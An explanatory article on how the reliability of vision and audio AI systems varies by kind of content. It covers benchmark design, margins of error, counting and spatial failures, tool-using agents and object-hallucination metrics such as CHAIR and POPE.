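# How reliable learned vision and audio systems are for different kinds of content

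## What does a learned perception system report, and when is a report reliable?

A learned perception system is a computer program that takes in an image, a video or a sound recording and produces a statement about its content. Radiology departments use such programs to mark suspicious regions on scans, and dictation software uses them to turn speech into text. They are "learned" because they are trained on examples rather than given hand-written rules for, say, what a kettle looks like. Engineers collect many examples paired with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network (a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) until its outputs mostly match those answers. A *report* is any output about the scene or recording, such as a label, a box around an object, a transcript or an answer to a question.

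How reliable a report is depends heavily on what it is about. A system that reads a street sign almost perfectly may miscount the people standing under it. An *error profile* lists the error rate for each kind of content separately, which shows differences that a single accuracy figure hides.

### Fitting a network to examples

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through a small example with 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels and labelled with one of ten categories. Of these, 60,000 are for training and 10,000 are set aside. The simplest network takes a picture as a list of 784 brightness values, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results to get ten scores, one per category. A function called softmax then turns the scores into ten positive numbers that sum to one, which serve as probabilities.

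Training requires a measure of how wrong the network is, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label. This is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average of this number over a batch of pictures, then does the same for the next batch, going through the whole set several times. Modern networks have many layers between the pixels and the scores, but they are trained on the same principle.

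That number depends only on the label, not on anything about shirts or shoes themselves. *Computer vision is badly defined*, a practitioner's essay, explains that a network comes to associate the word "bus" with whatever a few hundred thousand "bus" pictures have in common. Wrong labels make the association less precise.

People choose which labels to collect and then supply them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), another textbook, describes how ImageNet, the collection behind much of modern image classification, was labeled. Its makers searched the photo site Flickr for each of many nouns, then paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to judge whether each picture showed the thing named. The version most researchers use has 1,000 categories. Of these, 118 are dog breeds and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), so a classifier that uses them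 can tell terriers apart but has very few labels for people.

Statisticians treat such a collection as a sample from a larger source, called the *training distribution*. Here that source is roughly what Flickr returns for English nouns.

### What each type of system can output

A *classifier* picks one label from a fixed list, and it always picks one unless its makers add an option for "none of these". The clothing classifier's ten probabilities always sum to one, so it outputs a garment even when given a picture of a kettle. A *detector* outputs boxes, each with a category, so it can report several objects and where they are. A *segmentation model* does the same with outlines instead of boxes.

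A *vision-language model* takes an image and text and answers in text. It learns to predict the next word from pictures paired with text such as captions. Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, describe generation as sampling from p(next word | image, question, words so far). The answers can describe any kind of content, since anything can be put in words. The image is only one of three inputs, so the wording of the question and the words already generated can also shape the answer.

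Similar systems exist for sound. A *speech recogniser* learns from recordings paired with transcripts and outputs the words spoken. An *audio-language model* takes sound and text and answers in text, so a user can ask it whether a dog is barking or how many people are talking.

The types of vision system are becoming less distinct. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose systems tasks that used to need dedicated models, and had them write box coordinates and outlines as text where necessary. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 89.1 on object detection, compared with 78.4 for a dedicated detector. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 31.1 on the same task. Knowing that a product is a vision-language model is no longer enough to tell which reports it can make, or which it makes well.

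### Kinds of content and kinds of error

An example photograph shows a kitchen with a kettle on the hob. A bowl of four green apples is to the left of the hob, and a wooden spoon and a jar labelled "RICE" are next to the bowl. A tea towel with one frayed corner hangs from the oven door. Correct reports about the photograph might read as follows.

| Kind of content | A correct report |
|---|---|
| Presence | There is a kettle. |
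| Category | The fruit in the bowl are apples. |
| Attribute | The apples are green. |
| Count | There are four apples. |
| Position | The bowl is to the left of the hob. |
| Measured quantity | The worktop is 90 cm high. |
| Written words | The jar's label reads "RICE". |
| Incidental feature | One corner of the tea towel is frayed. |

A recording made in the same kitchen would add spoken words, such as "the water's boiling". The frayed corner is an *incidental feature*, a detail of this particular scene that no training label or question specified.

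A system can get this photograph wrong in different ways. If it is asked whether there is a spoon and says no, although the picture shows one, that is an *omission*. If it counts five apples or calls them pears, it has detected something real but described it incorrectly, which is a *misreport*. If it mentions a microwave, which the picture doesn't show, that is a *fabrication*. Omissions are harder to score than the other errors in free descriptions, because no description lists everything. Leaving out the frayed corner is hardly an error, but leaving out the kettle might be, depending on what the reader wanted from the caption.

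All of these occur in practice. Si and colleagues show an older open model, LLaVA-1.5, reporting no spoon in a picture of a person holding one, and reporting a sink in a picture that contains only a toilet. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) gives an example of a misreported category, in which a model describes apples as peaches. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a misreported measurement, in which a model gives the size of a 1 mm tumour on a CT scan as 3 mm.

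The technical literature calls most of these errors "hallucination" and classifies them in several incompatible ways. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing* separates non-existent objects from wrong categories, numbers, positions, sizes, states and colours. *HalluScope* (2026) has a single "object" type that covers wrong presence, wrong absence and wrong category, so an omission, a fabrication and a misreport can all be counted as the same type of error. Interpreting any published "hallucination rate" therefore requires checking which errors it includes. Grouping these errors together can also do harm. Si and colleagues tested a popular correction method on LLaVA-1.5 and found that it reduced omissions but produced noticeably more fabrications.

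### Reliability is a share, for one kind of content over one range of inputs

The *reliability* of a system is the share of its reports of a given kind that are correct, over a given range of inputs. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, put the statistical version this way: draw an input and its true label at random from a distribution, and ask how probable it is that the system's output equals the label. (Some philosophers they survey want more, such as correct output in situations that did not arise.)

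We also need a rule for what counts as correct. For a count, the rule can be an exact match with the true number. For a box, Rasheed and colleagues require the overlap between the predicted and true boxes to be at least half of the total area the two cover. Their detection score combines the share of predicted boxes that are right with the share of real objects found. Both fabrications and omissions therefore lower the score, and it is not a plain percentage of correct reports.

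A system's score varies with the kind of content. In the same evaluation, Astra scored 98.1 on reading text, 82.7 on counting and 77.0 on general visual recognition. It scored 23.8 on microscopy and pathology images, where the task includes naming the type of each cell nucleus. The benchmarks differ in difficulty and partly in scoring rule, so the scores don't cleanly rank the kinds of content, but they vary too much for one number to describe the whole system.

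The range of inputs matters just as much. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 picture questions that ordinary adults can answer within a minute, and threw out the ones that were easy for current models. Astra scored 27.5% on the counting questions, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. The same model's counting score in the other paper was 82.7. The teams may have run it with different settings, which could explain some of the gap, but I expect most of it comes from the difference between the two sets of pictures.

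In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained one network to tell whether a drawing contained a closed outline. It was right 99.95% of the time on new drawings made the same way, but its accuracy fell nearly to chance when they changed the width or colour of the lines. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) uses a milder change, with an easy and a hard version of the same test. InternVL3-8B, a small open model, scored 80.1% on the easy version and 41.3% on the hard one. That second score is lower than the 50% another model got on both versions by giving the same answer every time.

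### What a held-out test score supports

This share has to be measured on new examples, because a network can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising the answers. In a *held-out test*, developers set aside some labelled examples, train the system on the rest, and then score it on the ones they set aside. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* traces what may be the first such split to Woody Bledsoe, who received a set of 1,800 scanned characters from Bell Labs around 1960. He fitted his method to the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on 10 others, where it got about 60% of the characters wrong.

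A held-out score is still an estimate from a sample. Suppose the *n* test items are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the source of the inputs that the system will meet in use. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the score is likely to stray from the true accuracy:

P(|test score − true accuracy| > m) ≤ 2·exp(−2nm²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for m gives the 95% margin:

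m = √( ln(2/0.05) / (2n) )

The margin is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 items and 13.6 for 100. Halving it takes four times as many items. The formula is cautious because it holds for any true accuracy; the normal approximation in *Dive into Deep Learning* gives about one point for 10,000 items. Both margins apply to the share of correct reports over many inputs, so a user can't use them to determine whether a particular report is correct.

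An error profile can be imprecise even when the benchmark is large, because a benchmark with thousands of items may have very few for the kind of content a user cares about. HumanSightBench publishes its item counts, so its margins of error are easy to calculate under the generous assumption that the items are independent draws.

| Kind of content in HumanSightBench | Items | Astra, right in any of three tries | 95% margin |
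|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 2,876 | 65.6% | ±2.5 points |
| Character recognition | 484 | 53.9% | ±6.2 points |
| Colour | 156 | 65.4% | ±10.9 points |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | ±11.9 points |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0% | ±27.2 points |
| Actions and interactions | 10 | 60.0% | ±42.9 points |

On actions and interactions, Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max scored 90% to Astra's 60%, a difference of three questions. On counting, Astra would fail most of the items even if its true score were at the top of the margin of error. Interpreting the results for all 21 kinds of content in the benchmark together requires wider margins, because there are 21 chances of an unlucky sample. Keeping the overall risk at 5% widens the counting margin to 16 points.

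*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests 17 visual tasks with only five items each. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored zero on 11 of the tasks, but the margin for five items is 61 points, so a zero on any one task proves little. Across all 85 items, GPT-5.5 solved 9, or 10.6%, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. That gap is much larger than the 15-point margin for 85 items.

All of these margins rest on two assumptions. One is that the test items and the inputs in use come from the same distribution. An early digit recognition dataset violated this assumption. The US standards agency NIST took its training digits from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high school students. The makers of MNIST, for decades the standard digit benchmark, shuffled the two groups together before splitting them. An MNIST score therefore describes performance on the mixture,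 and measuring performance on teenagers' handwriting requires a test on that handwriting. Grote and colleagues note that statistical learning theory gives no guarantees once the distribution changes. Su and colleagues kept only questions that models find hard, so they do not offer their benchmark's scores as estimates of everyday error rates.

The other assumption is that nobody used the test data to choose the model. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows how breaking this assumption can inflate a score, using an example that involves no learning. Someone generates many predictors that answer a yes/no test at random, keeps those that happen to score above 50% on the test set, and combines their answers by majority vote. With 1,000 random predictors and 10,000 items, the combined predictor will score about 57% on that test set but 50% on new data. A developer who tries many versions of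 a model and keeps whichever does best on a public benchmark is doing something similar, though less crude.

Reusing a test set seems to do less harm in practice than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) cites replication studies in which popular benchmarks still tracked real progress after years of reuse. It suggests this is because competing models agree in their answers far more than their accuracy alone would imply, so testing a thousand of them causes less overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand unrelated models. Selecting which questions to include can also lower scores. Su and colleagues used models to screen out easy questions but do not name those models, so readers cannot tell whether the screening lowered some of the eight ranked systems' scores more than others.

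## Which kinds of visual content do current systems report well or badly?

Current vision systems read printed text about as accurately as people do, and the best system also matches people at describing where things are in a flat picture. They count less accurately and are poor at estimating distances and three-dimensional shapes. Most of the evidence comes from two broad studies published in autumn 2026. Both tested GPT-6 Astra, but their scores for counting and text differ widely, largely because the teams chose their questions differently.

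Rasheed and colleagues sorted 55 existing benchmarks into 34 capabilities. They tested Astra and five other general-purpose systems (Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.3) on these benchmarks with the same instructions and images, using the strongest reasoning setting that suited each task. They compared the results with published human scores on the same benchmarks or with the scores of models built for a single task.

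For HumanSightBench, Su and colleagues had one group of annotators write new questions and answers. Three other adults then answered each question independently. Each person had 60 seconds and could zoom in, and the question normally stayed only if all three got it right. The team also removed or rewrote questions that someone could answer without the picture. After these checks, the team dropped the questions that models already found easy. They report no human score because the procedure is meant to leave only questions that people can answer.

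The table below gives Astra's results from both studies. The existing benchmarks mostly score from 0 to 100, but the last two rows are errors, so lower is better there. The HumanSightBench column gives the percentage of questions on the nearest matching ability that Astra got right in at least one of three tries.

| Kind of content | Astra, existing benchmarks | Reference, same benchmarks | Astra, HumanSightBench |
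|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 98.0 (people) | 58.0% |
| Documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 (people) | 78.7% (charts) |
| Position in a flat image | 96.0 | 95.8 (people) | – |
| Relations in 3D or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 (people) | 56.5% (orientation and viewpoint) |
| Small differences between similar things | 86.1 | 96.5 (people) | 83.4% |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 (people) | 27.5% |
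| General recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 (people) | 66.7% |
| Boxes around objects | 89.1 | 78.4 (specialist) | – |
| Outlines of objects | 81.3 | 77.0 (specialist) | – |
| Positions of body joints | 75.2 | 83.6 (specialist) | – |
| Distance from the camera (error) | 0.63 | 0.44 (specialist) | – |
| 3D shape of a scene (error) | 1.40 | 0.61 (specialist) | – |

Where the reference is human, error rates make the comparison clearer. Astra's error rate for text is 1.9%, against 2.0% for people. For counting it is 17.3% against 6.0%, nearly three times as high, and for general recognition it is 23.0% against 1.1%, or about 21 times as high. (The human scores come from different groups of people on different benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little.)

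The six systems score similarly on some kinds of content and very differently on others. Their text-reading scores all fall between 93.8 and 98.1, so a user can expect any of them to read text well. Their scores for locating body joints range from 19.6 to 75.2, and their scores for drawing boxes around objects vary just as widely. Anyone who relies on a system to locate joints or objects needs that system's own scores.

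### Why the two studies disagree

Removing the questions that models answer well can greatly lower a score. Suppose a model answers 827 of 1,000 counting questions correctly, which is Astra's rate on the existing benchmarks. If screening removes 761 of the questions it got right and none of the 173 it got wrong, its score falls from 82.7% to 27.6% (66 of 239), although neither the model nor any question has changed.

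The same arithmetic applies to text. A model that reads 981 of 1,000 items correctly drops to 58% if screening keeps all 19 items it got wrong and only 26 that it got right. Su and colleagues do not report how many questions they removed, or how easy a question had to be before they removed it, so nobody can calculate the size of the effect. The pictures in the studies also differ in other ways. But both text scores can be accurate, because Astra rarely misreads text and HumanSightBench contains many of the rare cases where it does.

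HumanSightBench uses pass@3 scoring, which raises scores by counting a question as solved if any of three tries is correct. Astra's 27.5% on counting means that it solved 36 of the 131 questions at least once. Someone who asks a question once should expect an accuracy between 9.2%, if Astra got each of those 36 right only once, and 27.5%, if it got them right every time.

Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Blind-Spots-Bench* by asking each of 43 picture questions four times. GPT-5.5 was right 58.7% of the time on average, but got 74.4% of the questions right at least once. The choice of scoring rule can change which model comes first. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on average accuracy, 66.9% to 64.5%, but lost on getting at least one of four tries right, 76.7% to 83.7%. With so few questions, neither difference is enough to rank the two models, but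 a rule that requires only one success in several tries favours a model whose answers vary.

Their questions came from students on an AI course, who were assigned to find problems that looked easy to people but that the chatbots of October 2025 got wrong. On the 21 questions about counting things in a picture, the best model they tested scored 57.1%. They did not test Astra, but this score falls between its two counting scores. The results fit a pattern in which counting scores fall as people search harder for questions that models fail.

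The scores from Rasheed and colleagues are probably the closest to error rates in ordinary use, though that team too preferred benchmarks on which current systems still make mistakes. HumanSightBench is better for finding a system's weaknesses.

### How an average hides a weak kind of content

Suppose that 90% of the questions people put to a system concern content that it reports with 98% accuracy, and the other 10% concern content that it reports with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is

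0.90 × 98% + 0.10 × 40% = 92.2%

A buyer who sees only the 92.2% average cannot tell that the system is wrong more often than right on a tenth of the questions, because a system that scored 92.2% on every kind of content would have the same average. The average is also a poor guide for developers deciding what to improve, because raising accuracy on the strong content from 98% to 100% adds 1.8 points, the same as raising it on the weak content from 40% to 58%.

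Poor counting barely lowers a model's overall score on HumanSightBench, because counting questions make up only 4.6% of the benchmark, while questions about text, shapes and charts make up 70.9%. If Astra had failed every counting question, its overall score would have fallen from 65.6% to about 64.4%. Weighting the 21 abilities equally doesn't help much, because Astra's average is then 67.2%, which still doesn't show how well it counts.

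A higher overall score is also weak evidence of better counting. ByteDance's Seed-Evolving scored lower overall than Qwen-3.8-Max (58.4% against 63.9%) but solved more of the counting questions (26.0% against 22.9%). For a task such as counting stock on shelves, the counting score is a better guide than the overall score.

### Counting

Of the 21 abilities tested in HumanSightBench, counting had the lowest average score across the eight models, at 16.0%. The next lowest was reading out text, at 31.6%. In an earlier round of testing, before Astra's results were updated, 61.8% of the counting questions were never answered correctly by any of the eight models, compared with 16.0% of questions across the whole benchmark.

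One question is how many rings in a picture are the same colour as a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark that gave its human checkers 60 seconds and was supposed to exclude long manual counts. In three tries each, Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, Qwen-3.8-Max answered 39, 34 and 28, and Seed-Evolving answered 171, 150 and 150. The models' written working included coordinates for the rings, as if they had located each one. Su and colleagues call this pseudo-measurement. They present it as an illustration and do not know how common it is. A user could easily mistake the coordinates for evidence of a careful count, and the simplest way to check would be to ask again.

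*An Exam for Active Observers* measures counting more systematically, using eight tasks. It plots each model's answers against the true counts and fits a straight line. Perfect counting would give a slope of one, and every model's slope was well below that. The models missed a larger share of the items as the true count rose. Because these errors tend to be undercounts, averaging several of a model's answers would still give too low a number. A report of four apples in a bowl is therefore much more reliable than a report of forty people in a square.

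### Text and position

Current systems report text better than other visual content, but their accuracy varies with the reading task. Among the text questions that remained after screening in HumanSightBench, Astra solved 81.4% of those about layout, 58.3% of those in less common languages and 45.3% of those that asked for the content of a passage or label. Some failures involved replacing a misspelt word with the expected one. Qwen-3.8-Max did better than Astra at recognising individual characters (66.9% against 53.9%).

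*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares? (2026)* directly compares how well models read text with how well they locate things. Three models were asked to copy out fifteen 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. Each grid was presented as two different images, one with hash signs for filled cells and dots for empty ones, and the other with black squares on white and no gridlines.

The researchers scored the copies with F1, the measure that Rasheed and colleagues use for boxes, so missed cells and wrongly filled ones both lower the score. On the squares, the models scored between 29% and 39%, which was 34 to 54 points lower than on the characters. Their plain accuracy on the squares was 60% to 73%, but a model that marked every cell as empty would score 58% to 89%, depending on the grid, because only 10.7% to 41.8% of the cells were filled.

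The paper proposes that these models locate things accurately only when they can treat them as text. The missing gridlines may also explain part of the gap, because without them neighbouring black squares merge into one shape, while neighbouring characters stay separate. The experiment dates from February 2026, and Astra has since solved 92.6% of HumanSightBench's grid questions, compared with 54.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026. HumanSightBench's questions differ from the paper's, but the result suggests that the weakness has shrunk in at least one system.

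Models used to make mistakes about position even in very simple scenes. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a test, TableTest, from pictures of objects on a table and found that rewording a question without changing its meaning could make a model's answers worse. The best system has improved since then, with Astra scoring 96.0 on position in flat images, but the other five systems tested with it scored between 79.3 and 89.1.

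Wording can still cause errors, including wording that the model itself produces. In *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong (2026)*, models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering questions about position. These sentences sometimes stated false spatial relations, and the final answer then followed them instead of the image. Models also made errors when the sentences were true but the question used the converse relation. For example, a model might correctly write that the cup is left of the plate, then answer wrongly when asked whether the plate is right of the cup. Three of six leading commercial models used the image again when giving their final answer, which offers a way to avoid the problem.

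Current systems report orientation less reliably than position. HumanSightBench has 108 questions about which way something faces or how a scene looks from another viewpoint, and Astra answered 56.5% of them correctly. One picture shows a small fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look to the left. Asked where the fox was looking, Astra and three other models answered "toward the observer" on all three tries. Repeating the question would have made this wrong answer seem more reliable, although it would have shown that the ring counts were guesses.

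Systems also score lower on position when the images are specialised. Rasheed and colleagues asked them to mark described objects in satellite and aerial images, where the targets are often tiny. Astra scored 26.4 and the specialist 75.5. On two-dimensional medical images, where the task was mostly to draw a box around a finding, Astra scored 61.5 and the specialist 81.8. On three-dimensional scans, however, Astra scored 73.9 and the specialist 59.4, so neither result can be generalised to medical images as a whole.

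### Distances and shapes

A report that the worktop is 90 cm high differs from the others because it can be slightly wrong or wildly wrong. For distance, Rasheed and colleagues used a standard measure called absolute relative error:

error = average of |reported distance − true distance| ÷ true distance

Astra's error was 0.63, meaning its distances were off by 63% of the true value on average. With an error of that size, a wall four metres away would be reported as about 1.5 or 6.5 metres away. A few very large errors can raise the average considerably, so the typical error may be smaller. A program that reported every distance as zero would score exactly 1.00. Kimi K3 scored 1.00, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.19 and Qwen 3.8-Max 1.29.

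The error of general-purpose systems probably comes partly from how they produce distances. They often described a few surfaces and reference points and the researchers' software filled in the rest, whereas a specialist outputs a distance for every pixel. Astra's example map gets the broad layout of a room right but smooths away edges and fine surface detail. The specialist's error of 0.44 is also large, so switching to dedicated software would reduce the problem but not solve it.

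The gap is wider for reconstructing the shape of a scene from several views. Astra's error was 2.3 times the specialist's, and the other five systems did worse. Current systems are also weak at restoring damaged pictures faithfully, since the results can look convincing but contain altered details.

A system can also match a specialist and still be unreliable. In 3D object detection, a system must place a box around an object with the right position, size and rotation. Astra scored 17.3 out of 100 and the specialist 16.8, which Rasheed and colleagues count as reaching the reference level. When judging whether a robot arm will avoid hitting a kettle, the score of 17 matters more than the comparison with the specialist.

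### Tasks that need more than one look

ActiveVision, the benchmark in *An Exam for Active Observers*, consists of tasks that require a person to keep looking back at the picture, whereas many picture questions need only one look at the right place. Some tasks require a complete scan, such as counting the closed loops in a tangle of ropes. Others require following a path, such as a chain of arrows from a marked start to a labelled end. The rest require close comparison, such as counting the silhouettes on a sheet that exactly match a template.

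The designers chose arrangements that are hard to describe in words. Twenty dots scattered over a picture have 190 pairwise spatial relations, so a model that writes one summary of the picture and then reasons from the summary loses most of the information it needs. A program first draws each puzzle, which fixes the correct answer, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic photograph. The generator could change a count and make the answer wrong, but this can't have happened often, because the three human participants scored between 94.1% and 97.6% against the same answers.

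People scored 96.1%, taking about 34 seconds per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Fable 5 scored 3.5%. With extra reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved two of the 85 items, the same number it solved without the picture, so the image gave it no measurable advantage at that setting.

On the path-following tasks that ask for an ordered list, the models usually went wrong within the first one or two steps, and none completed any path correctly. On two of the comparison tasks, which ask for the parts that differ between two panels, they tended to answer that nothing differed. GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning missed 73% of the real differences and wrongly flagged 21% of the identical parts. At its three highest reasoning settings, it missed every real difference and flagged no identical parts.

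This testing took place in July 2026, before Astra's release, so the 10.6% may no longer describe the best available system. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.0% of HumanSightBench's 25 line-tracing questions and Astra solved 84.0%, a big change even for such a small set. Counting improved much less between the same two models, from 10.7% to 27.5%, so newer systems may do well on ActiveVision's path-following tasks but still fail at crowded scenes.

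### What extra reasoning and tools repair

A user who gets a poor answer can often get a better one by letting the model reason longer before it answers or by giving it tools, such as code that processes the image. Both help with some kinds of content.

In the tests by Rasheed and colleagues, extra reasoning raised Astra to the reference level on position in flat images and on 3D object detection. A model may recognise a chair immediately but need several steps to work out its size and rotation. The highest reasoning settings cost up to 13 times as much as the lowest, sometimes for a small gain. On ActiveVision, GPT-5.5 got two items right with no extra reasoning and nine at its highest setting, which cost nearly 100 times as much per item. Spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement.

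More reasoning cannot recover a detail that a model misread at the start. *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on physics and geometry problems, first in words alone and then with the diagram added. Depending on the model and the problem set, the models failed between 5.6% and 46.1% of the problems they had solved from the words once they also had the diagram. They would probably have failed some of those on a second attempt anyway, and on average the diagrams helped. But when the researchers replaced the diagram with an accurate description written by a person, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the image, so in those problems it could do the physics but had misread the diagram. Llama 4 Maverick recovered only 7%, so its main obstacle was the reasoning itself.

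Tools can be a remedy that takes fewer resources when the task breaks into simple steps. For example, Astra can count objects by marking each one with a point and then counting the points. Rasheed and colleagues found that tools improved counting, chart reading and marking findings on medical images, with an estimated overhead of 4% to 20%. Specialist models can also serve as tools, for example by supplying distances for a general-purpose model to compare. But tools don't always help. When Santelmo and colleagues let models run code on text-only puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 9 points and GPT-5.4 lost 5. In some of the failures, the code was correct but the input had been copied incorrectly.

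On ActiveVision, tools brought larger gains but cost much more to use. The researchers let three coding agents, which are models that write and run their own programs over many steps, process the images in any way.

| | Items solved, of 85 | Minutes per item | Cost per item | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 32 | 12.5 | $2.74 | $7.27 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 21 | 14.7 | $4.23 | $17.14 |
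| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 43 | 13.9 | $7.63 | $15.08 |
| People, on average | 81.7 | 0.6 | – | – |

The agents did best at comparing shapes, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits. They solved between 43% and 66% of those items. Codex solved one of the 25 path-following items, Opus 4.8 solved three and Fable 5 solved ten. No agent correctly counted the loops in a tangle of ropes.

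One agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of strands and beads photographed on cobblestones. In a connected network without crossings, the number of areas is the number of strands minus the number of beads, plus one. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, so the correct answer was ten. The agent used the right formula, but its code mistook cracks between the stones for parts of the network and counted 67 strands and 56 beads, so it answered twelve. In a maze task, another agent's code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor and drew a route through it. The agent inspected the drawing, concluded that the route never crossed a hedge and submitted it.

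## Can a report that an object is present or absent be trusted?

Current systems can usually identify whether a common object is present in a clear photograph, which is easier than counting how many there are. They are less reliable when the object is rare, or when it is absent but would fit the scene. Some systems will describe a picture even when none was provided.

A system can report an object that is absent or miss one that is present. Its *false-alarm rate* is the share of absent objects that it reports as present. Its *sensitivity* is the share of present objects that it reports, so a system with 95% sensitivity misses 5% of them. Both numbers are needed to judge a system, because always answering yes gives 100% sensitivity and always answering no gives a false-alarm rate of zero.

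### Measuring fabricated and missed objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, a score that compares the objects in a caption with those that people have marked or described in the picture. It has two versions:

CHAIRi = absent objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions that mention an absent object ÷ all captions

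If a caption of the kitchen photograph mentions a spoon, a bowl, apples and a microwave, one of the four objects is absent, so CHAIRi is 25%. The scoring program checks only for the 80 object types in COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, so it misses invented objects of any other type. In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions on the standard test named an absent object, depending on the captioning model.

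CHAIR does not count omissions, so a system can improve its score by describing less. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore reports CHAIR together with the share of real objects that the captions mention.

POPE replaces the caption with direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) built it from 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects were chosen at random, by how common they are in the collection, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. For a kitchen, random choice might produce a surfboard, while choosing by co-occurrence might produce a refrigerator.

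Three of the five models tested on the POPE benchmark answered yes to at least 95% of the questions. The best model, InstructBLIP, wrongly reported 16.5% of absent objects as present when the objects were chosen at random, and 44.6% when they were ones that often appear alongside objects in the image. These rates are calculated from its published accuracy and share of yes answers. POPE's main score is F1, which gives 66.7 out of 100 to a model that always answers yes, so a model that scores in the sixties may be unable to tell present objects from absent ones.

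*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) scored presence, attributes and relations separately on 1,004 images. The relation questions are about whether two objects are touching. OpenAI's GPT-4V, the strongest of the nine models tested, had F1 scores of 94.5 for presence, 82.2 for attributes and 83.2 for relations. The presence questions are all about absent objects, so that score reflects false reports of presence but not missed objects, and a model that always answered no would get full marks.

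AMBER also scores free descriptions. GPT-4V fabricated 4.6% of the objects it mentioned, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one fabrication. The second figure matters more to a reader who needs a whole description to be right.

### Newer models and corrected labels

Many newer open models exceed 90% on both kinds of POPE question, so errors in the labels matter more. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. The original annotators had labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the "no" answers were wrong.

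The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the questions about random objects, most models' false alarms roughly doubled, because some "yes" answers previously counted as correct had matched mistaken labels. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding a harder test, DASH-B, because the corrections make POPE only slightly harder.

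The way a program reads the answers can matter as much as the labels. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose vocabulary has separate entries for "yes" and "Yes", each with and without a leading space. The model always produced the capitalised forms with a leading space. A program that compared the model's scores for the lower-case forms without the space misread 924 of its 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". This lowered the measured F1 from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers were the same.

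Six papers that Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed claim to reduce fabrication in this model, and five report gains smaller than that 6.1-point shift. None states how the model's answers were read. The gains may still be real if each paper used one method throughout, but scores from different papers can't be safely compared.

These tests cover open models, most of them much weaker than the best systems of 2026. Astra's score for drawing boxes around objects is more recent, but it combines both kinds of error, so a user can't work out the rate of either one from it.

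### Why most reports of a rare object can be false

Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. In many real uses, such as searching security footage for a weapon, nearly every image lacks the object. Suppose that it appears in 1% of images, and that a system has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 images:

- 100 contain the object, and the system reports it in 95 of them.
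- 9,900 do not contain it, and the system reports it in 495 of them.

The system reports the object 590 times and is right 95 times, or 16%. In general, for an object present in a share p of images,

P(present | reported) = sensitivity × p ÷ [sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p)]

When the object is in half of the images, the same system's reports that it is present are right 95% of the time. If the object were in 1% of the images, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.11% for 90% of those reports to be right.

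The rates in this example are realistic. The table applies the formula to four models' error rates on the corrected POPE labels, averaged over the three ways of choosing absent objects.

| Model | Present objects missed | False-alarm rate | "Yes" is right if half of images have the object | "Yes" is right if 1% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2-4B | 4.7% | 5.4% | 95% | 15% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 6.6% | 3.9% | 96% | 20% |
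| PaliGemma2-3B | 9.9% | 2.9% | 97% | 24% |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 0.2% | 20.6% | 83% | 5% |

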